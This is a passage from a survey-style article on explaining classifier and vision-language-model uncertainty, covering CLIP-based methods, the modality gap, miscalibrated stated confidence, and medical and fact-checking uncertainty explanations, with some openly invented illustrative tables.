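To check the map, they looked for the ImageNet classes whose mapped activations were closest to a phrase. For "red food", one of the best matches was the American lobster. In a test with labelled attributes, the mapped activations detected whether an attribute was present with an AUROC of 0.8. The map preserves much of the information about an image, but not all of it. It also describes only what the classifier's activations contain, and some of that may not affect the classifier's output.

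### From uncertain images to a phrase

With such a map, one could look for a name for the cause of a classifier's uncertainty in five steps.

1. Compute the predictive entropy for many images, and select an uncertain group and a certain group.
2. Average the classifier's activations in each group, which gives $u$ for the uncertain images and $c$ for the certain ones.
3. Subtract $c$ from $u$.
4. Map the difference into CLIP's space. The constant $b$ cancels, because $(Wu + b) - (Wc + b) = W(u - c)$.
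5. Rank a list of phrases by how closely their embeddings match the result.

In an invented example with very short vectors, suppose a classifier's activations average (5, 3, 2) for photographs of wolves it is uncertain about and (2, 1, 1) for those it is certain about. The difference is (3, 2, 1). If the map adds the third number to each of the other two, it turns this difference into (4, 3). The table compares (4, 3) with the embeddings of three phrases.

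| Phrase | Invented embedding | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "snow" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "blurred" | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| "indoors" | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 |

The procedure would return "snow". Both groups have to contain the same kind of animal, because if most of the uncertain photographs showed wolves and most of the certain ones showed poodles, the best phrase might be "wolf". Even with wolves in both groups, the result describes only how the groups differ, which may not be why the classifier is uncertain. For example, photographers may keep further away from wolves in snow, and the classifier may be uncertain because the animals look small.

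Most published methods that resemble this procedure explain errors or predictions instead of uncertainty. The difference matters because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a sharp photograph, or right but uncertain about a blurred one.

### Describing errors in words

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) is a method for describing groups of images on which a classifier often makes mistakes. It converts the images into CLIP embeddings and groups those with similar embeddings, true labels and predicted labels. It then averages each group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common label, and returns the phrase that best matches the difference. The subtraction prevents it from describing a group of wolves as just "wolf".

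Researchers tested Domino on ordinary photographs, using groups of errors whose shared property they knew. Out of thousands of phrases, Domino ranked the property's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the type of error.

Domino uses CLIP's embeddings even when the classifier is a different model. When the researchers grouped images by the classifier's own activations instead, the share of correct images among the ten highest-ranked fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The difference was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading property, such as sky in photographs of birds. CLIP may detect properties that the classifier's activations barely represent. This makes it better at describing a group of images, but its description may not explain the classifier's behaviour.

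The method also works on sensor data if there is text to learn from. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and the reports written about them. With this model's embeddings, the method found the right recordings 70% of the time, compared with 53% with the activations of an ordinary seizure classifier. For sound, the method would similarly need recordings with written descriptions. Tables usually don't need added text, because their columns already have names, such as "age".

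A different approach is to use text in place of images. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, trained classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings and then gave them the embeddings of sentences. This let them estimate, for example, how well a classifier would recognise waterbirds on land without collecting photographs of such birds. They trained one classifier on birds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and another on orange triangles and green squares.

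| Images | Accuracy estimated from text | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |

The estimates for birds are very close. Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles among the errors they correctly identified, but the classifier recognised 99% of the actual images of pink triangles. A description can therefore reveal a problem that exists only in the text version of the input. The estimates also depend on the wording. For photographs of faces, the correlation between estimated and real accuracy rose from 0.10 with a single sentence per group to 0.72 when the researchers used the probability of the correct label and several better-worded sentences.

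They also used text to measure which properties influence a prediction. Adding "ocean" to descriptions of birds raised the average probability of "waterbird" by 0.31. This does not show whether adding "ocean" makes the classifier more or less uncertain. With two labels, a rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the entropy from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces it from 1 bit to 0.72. The researchers could have calculated the change in entropy from the same descriptions.

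Later work has mostly improved the diagnosis of errors:

- *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) lets CLIP stand in for other classifiers, so that developers can test them with text as well.
- *HiBug2* (2025) names visual attributes before it looks for groups of errors. It found about 500 such groups for CLIP itself.
- *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to write an explanation for each mistake of an object detector and then to summarise the explanations.
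- *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose possible patterns of failure, which a vision-language model then tries to locate in the images.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that explanations from a second model are not directly connected to the classifier's own calculation. Their method instead requires a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts such as "asymmetry" and then calculates the label from them. The method switches each concept on or off and measures how much the label probabilities change. This too explains errors, not uncertainty, because the probabilities can change a lot while their entropy stays the same.

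### Explaining predictions and uncertainty

Other methods name the reasons for individual predictions. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) show that a simple map into CLIP matched a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat" to the phrase "cushions", because cushions filled much of the picture. Their method, TEXTER, first finds the units in the network that contributed most to the label. It then generates an artificial image that strongly activates those units and maps that image into CLIP's space. TEXTER's phrase for this photograph was "whisker spots". Explaining uncertainty would require choosing the units by their contribution to the entropy instead.

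Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, divide the score that CLIP gives a label among named concepts. If $c_x^{(j)}$ and $c_k^{(j)}$ measure how strongly concept $j$ matches the image and label $k$, the label's score is

$$s_k = \sum_j c_x^{(j)}\, c_k^{(j)}$$

One could use this method to explain uncertainty by comparing the two highest-scoring labels. If "husky" and "wolf" had almost equal scores, the concepts that favoured each would show why neither scored clearly higher. But a sum that reproduces the prediction well can still have misleading parts. When the researchers put much more weight on matching CLIP's original predictions, accuracy on familiar kinds of object rose from 67.5% to 68.0%, but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations.

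*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains uncertainty with named concepts. Its model represents each label as a list of concepts that should be present or absent, and compares an image with that list. Suppose the list for a bird species includes a red breast and excludes webbed feet. A weak score for the red breast and a moderate score for webbed feet would both add to the uncertainty, and a chart would show how much each contributes. The method works only for models built on such concepts, and it cannot name a cause outside those concepts, such as motion blur.

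Text can also help to predict errors without explaining them. ViLU is a small network that estimates the probability that CLIP has chosen the wrong label. In one example, CLIP is highly confident that an American Eskimo dog is a Siberian husky. ViLU calculates the probability from the embeddings of the image and the chosen label, and a weighted average of the embeddings of all the candidate labels. It uses text but returns only a number. Lafon and colleagues could report which labels got the most weight in the average, but that would at best indicate which labels the classifier might have confused, not why. *FUSE* (2026), which combines estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for vision-language models, also works with numbers only.

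### Why the name can be wrong

CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, but *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that they occupy separate regions of it. The two networks' outputs are already separate before training, and training keeps a distance between them. If every text embedding were shifted by the same vector, the ranking of phrases would not change, because the shift would add the same amount to every phrase's score. Zhang and colleagues found that the shift is nearly constant when they averaged over all the images and captions of one kind of object, but varies more between individual pairs. This variation can put the wrong phrase first.

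A partial remedy is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on images had an F1 score (maximum 1) of 0.68 on images and 0.54 on text. This centring raised the text score to 0.62. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which closing the gap after training worsened performance.

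The list of phrases is another source of error, because the procedure always ranks some phrase first. If the model is uncertain about photographs because of motion blur and the list contains only objects and places, the procedure will still return an object or a place. Developers often have a language model write the list from the names of the labels. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) collects exactly 25 concepts per label and, if too few pass a check with CLIP, drops the check. For "cat", a list written from the label's name would probably include whiskers and fur but not poor lighting. An explanation of uncertainty also needs phrases about image quality, unusual viewpoints and objects outside the classifier's labels.

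Adding thousands of phrases can make it harder to identify the relevant ones. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) analysed a case in which only one concept influences the prediction. The chance that a standard method ranks that concept first falls exponentially as the number of irrelevant concepts grows.

They therefore estimate an error for each concept's score. A concept may be hard to see in an image, or the classifier's activations may contain no information about it. Let $\cos\theta$ be CLIP's similarity between an image and a concept. The program then searches the classifier's activations for the direction that best reproduces CLIP's scores for that concept over a set of images, and $\cos\alpha$ measures how well it does. The estimated strength $m$ and its error $s$ are

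$$m = \cos\theta\,\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\,\sin\alpha$$

Suppose CLIP's similarity between a photograph and "snow" is 0.6. If the classifier represents snow well, with $\cos\alpha = 0.99$, the estimate is 0.59 ± 0.11. If it barely represents snow, with $\cos\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.06 ± 0.80, which is too imprecise to justify naming snow as the cause of the classifier's uncertainty. These formulas account for the first two problems. A third arises when a concept is missing from the set of images, because then there is no evidence about its importance.

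Piratla and colleagues use these errors to make explanations of predictions more reliable. They calculate the uncertainty of the explanation, not of the classifier's label. Such estimates can also fail on unclear images. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows examples in which a probabilistic concept model is confident about concepts that are hard to see.

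### Vision-language models that describe their own doubt

Vision-language models accept images and answer in text, so they can describe their uncertainty without relying on CLIP to supply the words, but they may not do so unless the prompt allows it. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked six models to classify a very noisy photograph of a cat. Llama 3.2 11B answered "dog", and two other small models answered "person" and "automobile". When the prompt allowed "unknown" for ambiguous images, all six models answered "unknown".

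In another test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 3B a picture of random lines and asked whether it was a normal electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and answered "normal". After they added "unknown" as an option for other kinds of picture, the model described intersecting lines that did not resemble an electrocardiogram. This is a good explanation, but the picture was the same both times, so the permitted answers evidently influenced the model's description.

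Allowing models to respond "unknown" did not help when they lacked specialist knowledge. Wang and Nalisnick asked a model to describe the same image several times, and its captions usually varied more for noisy photographs than for clear ones. But the captions hardly varied for a galaxy whose spiral arms human annotators disagreed about. A model without the knowledge to identify the important details may not detect that they are unclear.

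Stated confidence can also be almost independent of image quality. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and damaged the photographs in several ways. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, using either the model's stated confidence or the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

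| Photographs | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The figures for undamaged photographs depend on a single mistake, so they are weak evidence. The next three rows are better evidence that token probabilities contain information missing from the stated confidence. Neither measure worked well on very dark photographs. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance, but the model still stated an average confidence of 87%. A simple program that measures brightness would have given a better warning.

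The model is small even for an open model. Ferdous cites a 2025 test in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus were also overconfident about damaged images, but newer models have long replaced those three. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) describes the effect of model size on stated confidence as contested.

A model can also state separate levels of confidence in what it sees and in its reasoning. This would be a crude but useful explanation, because low visual confidence would suggest taking a better photograph. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether such scores depend on the analysis that the model writes before them. Varying parts of the text written by Qwen3-VL-8B barely changed the distribution of its visual confidence scores in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training to improve calibration. The scores are therefore largely independent of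 the written analysis, which a reader would naturally take as the reason for them.

Repeated sampling doesn't always reveal visual ambiguity. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) examined questions that a model had answered wrongly. When the model's internal representation of the image was confident, its sampled answers varied little, but they varied much more when the image was slightly altered. A vision-language model may therefore settle on one interpretation of an image before it writes anything, and any explanation it writes would then assume that interpretation.

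Text next to an image can influence a model even more than the image does. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, added false descriptions to images and asked ten models questions about them, with a warning that the text might be wrong. They looked at cases in which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. If $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of these cases in which the model kept to each answer when it had both, its preference for text is

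$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false text | Preference for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

These results come from general questions about photographs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them already resisted false text fairly well. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only reduced its preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%.

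The same preference could affect explanations of uncertainty, which Deng and colleagues did not ask for. If a user uploads a sharp photograph with the comment "sorry, it's blurry", a model might name blur as the reason for its uncertainty. Researchers could test this by adding the comment to sharp photographs and counting how often the model gives blur as the reason.

### Changing the named property

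When CLIP or a vision-language model names a property as the reason for uncertainty, the deciding test is to change that property and measure the uncertainty again, as with reasons found in text. If the reason given is that a photograph is too dark, for example, one can retake it in better light.

For a classifier that is uncertain about wolves in snow, an image editor could replace the background. Editing can itself affect the entropy, so the test needs comparisons. Here are some invented results:

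| Change to the photographs | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 bits |
| Replace the snow with grass | 0.4 bits |
| Replace the snow with sand | 0.4 bits |
| Replace the snow with different snow | 0.9 bits |

This pattern would support "snow" as a cause. If snow is the cause, adding it to photographs the classifier was certain about should increase its uncertainty. If replacing the original backgrounds with different snowy ones also reduced the entropy to 0.4 bits, the cause would more likely be something else in the original backgrounds, such as a distracting fence.

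Some properties are hard to edit in an image, but a program can remove them from the activations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this to explain predictions and errors. They use CLIP to find a direction for each named concept, and linear maps to convert between CLIP's space and that of the classifier. If $z$ is an activation and $r$ is a concept's direction, with length 1, the closest activation without the concept is

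$$z' = z - (z \cdot r)\,r$$

For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (4, 3) gives (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along that direction. The program then runs the rest of the classifier on the edited activation $z'$ and checks whether the label changes. To test a cause of uncertainty, it would instead compare the entropy of the classifier's output before and after the removal.

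Canizales and colleagues also remove several concepts at once, because removing one may not change the prediction. For some photographs of ships, the prediction changed only when they removed both "bay" and "countryside". Uncertainty could behave the same way. If a photograph is both dark and blurred, correcting either fault alone might leave the classifier just as uncertain, even though both contribute. Removing a concept can also disturb related ones, since the directions for "snow" and "winter" probably overlap. A fair test would therefore also remove unrelated concepts, to check that this does not lower the entropy by the same amount.

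## Using expert knowledge to explain uncertainty in medicine and other professions

A person or a second model can explain a classifier's uncertainty only with the reasons they come up with. Some professions already have written lists of reasons. Medical associations publish diagnostic criteria, the findings a patient must have before a doctor can be confident of a diagnosis. Comparing a patient's record with these criteria can supply a reason for doubt that the model's output does not include. A criterion may be unmet, a necessary test may be missing, or two diseases may fit the same findings. The oncologist in egRUE's lung-cancer case gave a reason of this kind, noting that "Smoker: yes" leaves out how much the man smokes.

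Doctors often explain their uncertainty in writing. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark on expressions of certainty in clinical text, includes a scan report stating that badly timed contrast dye limited the view and that a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) "cannot be excluded". This explains the uncertainty and suggests a remedy, repeating the scan. A list of possible diseases would do neither. *Green Shielding* (2026) therefore counts a chatbot's medical answer as uncertain only if it explicitly states that information is missing or unclear, so naming several diagnoses is not enough.

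### From scores to a reason

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, describe a system in which a language model extracts findings from a doctor's note and a separate program applies medical rules to them. Their example is a 58-year-old smoker whose chest feels heavy when he climbs stairs and recovers when he rests. Both his parents had heart attacks in their fifties. His electrocardiogram shows unspecific changes, and his troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal. The system gives these scores:

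| Diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|
| Stable angina (poor blood supply to the heart during exertion) | 0.72 |
| Chest pain from outside the heart | 0.18 |
| Heart attack | 0.10 |

The entropy is about 1.12 bits, which does not help a doctor decide what to do. The next step is to compare the findings with each diagnosis. Pain on exertion, smoking and the family history favour angina, while the normal troponin counts against a heart attack. The electrocardiogram is inconclusive, and there is no exercise test in the note. An uncertainty explanation could be: "Angina is most likely, but the electrocardiogram does not confirm it. A treadmill test would help." The system's explanation mostly lists reasons for angina, so it explains the 0.72 probability of angina better than the 0.28 probability of other diagnoses.

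A doctor can test a reason by changing its weight. If a cardiologist finds the pain atypical and lowers the weight of that finding, the score for angina falls by 0.17 to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of an immediate X-ray of the heart's arteries. The size of the fall measures how much the score depended on the description of the pain. But the printed rules do not fully explain the scores. The rule for a heart attack requires elevated troponin, which this patient does not have, so the heart attack score of 0.10 must come from a part of the calculation that the explanation omits.

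On hospital records, the system's first diagnosis was correct in 57.2% of cases, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4o. On online consultations, after the researchers removed unsuitable cases, GPT-4o was correct in 49.9% and the system in 47.0%. They did not report how well calibrated the scores are.

### Training models to notice missing evidence

ConfiDx is a set of language models that learned to compare a patient's record with diagnostic criteria. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a diagnosis uncertain if the record has too little evidence to meet the criteria. They collected criteria for 18 heart, liver and hormonal diseases from professional guidelines and then created cases with a known source of uncertainty.

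1. They removed the diagnosis from real hospital notes, along with other details that could reveal it.
2. A group of cooperating language-model programs marked the passages that provided evidence for each criterion.
3. They masked some of this evidence in half of the notes, so that at least one criterion was no longer met.
4. Medical experts checked that the masking had not changed the diagnosis.

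In one such note, the most likely diagnosis was acute liver failure, but the criterion "no prior history of cirrhosis" was not met. The patient might instead have had long-standing cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) that had suddenly worsened, which requires different treatment. ConfiDx recognised and explained this uncertainty, while the same model without the extra training gave the wrong diagnosis.

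The researchers trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 notes. Each model learned to name the disease, list the evidence for it, decide whether the evidence was complete and explain what was missing. For the explanations, the researchers compared the model's reasons with the correct ones item by item during training.

Zhou and colleagues report the share of uncertain notes that the models found (recall, $R$) and the F1 score. The article does not give the share of warnings that were right (precision, $P$), but it follows from the other two:

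$$P = \frac{F_1\,R}{2R - F_1}$$

The table also includes a trivial program that calls every note uncertain. Half of the notes in each test set were uncertain, so this program would be right half the time.

| Model and notes | Uncertain notes found | F1 | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained model, familiar diseases | 6% | 0.102 | About 50% |
| Best ConfiDx scores, familiar diseases | 66% | 0.709 | 77% |
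| ConfiDx average, another hospital | 50% | 0.569 | 67% |
| ConfiDx average, unfamiliar diseases | 47% | 0.497 | 53% |
| Program that calls every note uncertain | 100% | 0.667 | 50% |

ConfiDx distinguished complete from incomplete evidence fairly well for the diseases it had trained on. For six diseases not in its training data, it flagged 47% of the notes with incomplete evidence, but also about 42% of those with complete evidence. Zhou and colleagues call this fair robustness, because the untrained models flagged only 5% of the notes with incomplete evidence. However, the 47% and 42% rates are so close that a warning about an unfamiliar disease gave little information about whether the evidence was incomplete.

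Part of what the models learned may have been to report missing evidence more often. After training on a tenth of the notes, a model found 15% of the uncertain ones. Duplicating the same tenth until the training set reached its original size raised this to 53%, although the copies added no medical information.

Explaining the uncertainty was harder than detecting it. The trained models gave 21% to 25% of the correct explanations for familiar diseases, up from an average of 2% before training, and 14% to 19% for unfamiliar ones. The models also often got the diagnosis wrong, which makes even a correct list of what is missing for that disease of little use.

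Zhou and colleagues also had medical experts work with ConfiDx on 200 notes about unfamiliar diseases. Without help, the experts did better than the model on all four tasks. With the model's help, one group of experts improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and by 26.3% at explaining it, but hardly at all at diagnosis. Because the answer key consisted of unmet criteria, these gains suggest that the experts compared the notes with the criteria more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether patients would have received better care. Masking also creates only one kind of uncertainty, while real notes also contain contradictory findings and unusual forms of a disease.

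### X-ray reports that state doubt

Radiologists routinely hedge in their reports, and researchers have trained models to do the same. *CURV* teaches a model to express a suitable degree of confidence and to write out the reasoning between its findings and its conclusion. In *UR2-MLLM*, by Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), a small model that hedges about part of a chest X-ray can also output that part's location, process that part again and then continue reasoning.

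The model had only limited success in choosing which X-rays to look at again. The researchers counted 35% of the X-rays as needing a second look. After learning from written examples, the model took a second look at 25.5% of all X-rays and 25.6% of those that needed one, which is no better than random choice. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 51.6% and 64.3%.

Training also narrowed the model's vocabulary. Radiologists used "appears" 2.03 times per thousand words, and the final model used it 8.11 times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hedges are a coarse measure of diagnostic uncertainty. According to *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), radiologists express doubt differently even when their interpretations are similar, so a model that imitates them also learns their personal habits.

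A model that imitates experts' hedges may learn their errors too. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared the wording of 2,662 chest X-ray reports with the results of matching CT scans, which are more detailed. For excess fluid in the lungs, it recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to give a calibrated confidence score for each report or sentence instead of imitating hedges. Radiologists can use the scores to find the sentences that most need checking, but the scores don't explain why the model is uncertain.

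### Doubt about the case and doubt in the model

If a rib hides part of a lung, a radiologist might use the word "may" in the diagnosis. A model trained on such reports learns to write "may" about similar images, even if it would give the same diagnosis every time it was sampled. The hedge is then appropriate for the case but does not describe the model's own uncertainty.

Case uncertainty means that the available evidence leaves the diagnosis open for anyone who examines it, while model uncertainty means that one model spreads its probability over several diagnoses. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". A pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before a test.

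| | The model's answers agree | The model's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| The record meets the criteria | No reason for doubt | The model may not have learned the disease |
| A criterion is unmet | The model is overconfident | The unmet criterion may be the cause |

In the lower right cell, an explanation based on the criteria can be medically correct but unrelated to why the model was uncertain, which might have been an odd abbreviation in the note. The lower left cell is also a practical problem. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced treatments in medical evidence with made-up words, non-medical terms or toxic substances. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed the probability they gave to their chosen answers. The median probability stayed above 0.9, even with the prompt that made them answer "uncertain" most often.

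In *Position Paper*, Fan (2025) argues for combining research on explanations with research on uncertainty estimates. (This is not the Fan who developed the chest-pain system.) The paper proposes that clinicians should be able to trace a model's uncertainty to its source and act on it, for example by ordering another test. It also matches gaps in medical knowledge with gaps in what a model has learned. That can mislead, because doctors may understand a disease well even if the model saw only three cases of it. The correct explanation would then be that the model has seen few cases, not that doctors know little about the disease.

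A clinical reason for uncertainty needs to be tested in the same way as a reason given for an image model, by changing the evidence and measuring the uncertainty again. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) ran a similar test, but on predictions rather than uncertainty. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from patients' records greatly reduced a Qwen model's preference for that diagnosis but did not change its first choice. A test that records only whether the answer changes, such as the one in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), would miss an effect like this.

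ConfiDx's masked notes would suit such an experiment. Suppose a model's sampled answers vary for the liver patient, and the explanation is that the note does not mention whether he had cirrhosis. Researchers could add different sentences to the note and sample the answers again. These results are invented:

| Sentence added | Entropy | Leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 bits | Acute liver failure |
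| "No history of cirrhosis" | 0.3 bits | Acute liver failure |
| "Known cirrhosis for six years" | 0.3 bits | Worsening cirrhosis |
| "No history of asthma" | 0.9 bits | Acute liver failure |

This pattern would be good evidence for the explanation because either answer to the question about cirrhosis resolves the model's uncertainty in the medically correct direction, while an irrelevant sentence has no effect. If the sentence about asthma also reduced the entropy to 0.3 bits, the model might just be reacting to a longer note. The comparison matters because a changed output does not by itself prove that an explanation was faithful, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Researchers should also repeat the test on many patients, including some for whom the explanation names a different missing fact.

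### What patients want to know

Patients need a plain-language explanation of both kinds of uncertainty. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, studied feedback on OPIS, a public tool that estimates the chance of having a baby through in-vitro fertilisation (IVF). For one 34-year-old woman, it shows a 35.04% chance after one complete cycle of treatment, with a note that about 35 out of 100 such couples would have a baby.

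The 35% expresses uncertainty about the outcome but not about the estimate itself. OPIS uses a model built on British data from 1999 to 2008, and treatment has improved since then. The model also leaves out body weight and smoking, which affect fertility. The two decimal places make the estimate look far more precise than it can be for one person.

Of 44 people who gave feedback, 37 were patients, and 24% of these did not understand what their results meant. Their most common question was whether the prediction still applied to them, given some personal characteristic that the tool had not asked about. Sivaprasad and Reiter call such characteristics "unknown knowns", because the patient knows about them and the model does not include them. Their proposed design covers four questions:

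| Question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| What does my result mean? | A written explanation of the chance, compared with the present graph |
| How certain is the prediction for me? | The confidence of the individual prediction, not only the tool's overall accuracy |
| Why did I get this result? | An account of the model's reasoning, which the patient can explore in a dialogue |
| Does it apply to me if the tool left something out? | Newer data, data from other countries and expert knowledge |

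A heart-disease model in the same paper shows why overall accuracy does not answer the second question. The model was right for 92% of the people in its test data. It classed two groups of patients as low risk, one with 1,519 people in the data and the other with 19. Telling a patient in the smaller group "This estimate is based on only 19 people like you" would give them a true and understandable reason to doubt the model. The paper instead measures confidence with a p-value and wrongly treats a value of zero as 100% confidence.

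The tool may have to answer the fourth question with "we don't know". If the developers have no data on how smoking changes the estimate, the tool can tell a smoker that it ignores smoking and that her chance is probably lower, but it cannot calculate by how much. Sivaprasad and Reiter planned to test patients' understanding with comprehension tasks rather than ratings, but their paper describes only the design and reports no results.

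### When the doubt concerns interpretation or values

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that some professional uncertainty is about interpretation rather than missing knowledge, and that a percentage is the wrong way to express it. They call this hermeneutic uncertainty and include uncertainty about ethical values in it. In their example, a patient visits a doctor often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to interpret the symptoms, whether to ask directly and what to write in the record, knowing that disclosure could endanger the patient. People with the same facts may reasonably disagree about these decisions.

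A teacher may similarly wonder whether a student's unusual reading of a religious theme is a weak analysis or reflects a different culture. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that software for assessing essays should mark which comments concern culturally contested interpretations and which concern technical faults. Medical software might draw attention to "family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and suggest giving the patient more time to talk. They want professionals to work out the wording together, for example in teams of physicians, ethicists and patient advocates. They fear that a system that reports only probabilities would gradually weaken doctors' ability to notice anything else.

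The best reply is that the doctor must still act, and numbers can help to separate facts from values. Suppose the probability of abuse is $p$. Asking about it does an amount of good $B$ if there is abuse and an amount of harm $C$ if there is not. Asking is then better on balance if

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

A doctor who considers the good nine times as large as the harm should ask when the probability is above 10%. With a ratio of four, the threshold is 20%, and with a ratio of nineteen, it is 5%. If the probability is 30%, all three doctors should ask, despite their different values. If it is 8%, only the third should ask. The decision then depends on how one weighs the good against the harm, and the explanation can include this. The calculation shows when the doctors need to discuss the ethical question, though it does not resolve it.

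Delacroix and colleagues accept that mathematical treatments of moral uncertainty offer principled methods for individual decisions, but they object that such methods can cut short the discussions in which a profession develops its standards. They could add that $B$ and $C$ are not fixed, because the harm of asking depends on how the doctor asks and whether the patient's partner is in the room. That variation is a good reason not to let software make the decision. But the paper reports no experiment showing that probabilities weaken professional judgment, and its own proposal needs a threshold, since the software must display its suggestion for some patients and not for others. A team that sets this threshold also decides how many unnecessary suggestions it will accept for each case of abuse it finds, even if it never writes down a number.

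## What explanations of uncertainty do for the people who read them

Warren and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether uncertainty explanations help people. They recruited 208 people online and showed them verdicts from a fact-checking model, including the one about the windmill. Each participant assessed eight claims. The screen showed the model's verdict, its certainty score and two boxes that opened to reveal the evidence. The groups differed only in the text that accompanied the score:

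- 70 people read an uncertainty explanation, which CLUE generated from agreements and conflicts in the evidence.
- 69 people read a verdict explanation, in which the same model gave reasons for its verdict.
- 69 people read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the score.

Half of the verdicts were wrong, equally often at high and low certainty, so the score could not help participants find the errors.

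In a trial run, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the model. The final version therefore asked them to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" within five minutes for each claim, so it measures how people use a model's advice rather than how well they check facts.

### Liking an explanation and deciding well

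An explanation can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged, so it helps to separate five of them:

- Liking: whether readers find the explanation helpful.
- Understanding: whether they can tell when and why the model is uncertain.
- Checking: whether they look at evidence beyond the explanation.
- Reliance: how often they follow the model.
- Correct decisions: whether they follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

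The experiment covered all of these except understanding. The figures for good decisions average two shares, the share of correct predictions that people used and the share of wrong predictions that they did not use.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Used right predictions | 71% | 76% | 73% |
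| Used wrong predictions | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Good decisions | 70% | 68% | 69% |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare score, but they did not prefer explanations of the uncertainty to explanations of the verdict. Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .164). People who read uncertainty explanations used fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones than people who read verdict explanations, so the two groups' decisions were almost equally good.

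The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Its sample size was chosen to detect medium-sized effects. Each of the two explanation groups made about 280 decisions on wrong predictions. Even if these decisions were independent, the difference of 7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the true effect could range from zero to about 15 points.

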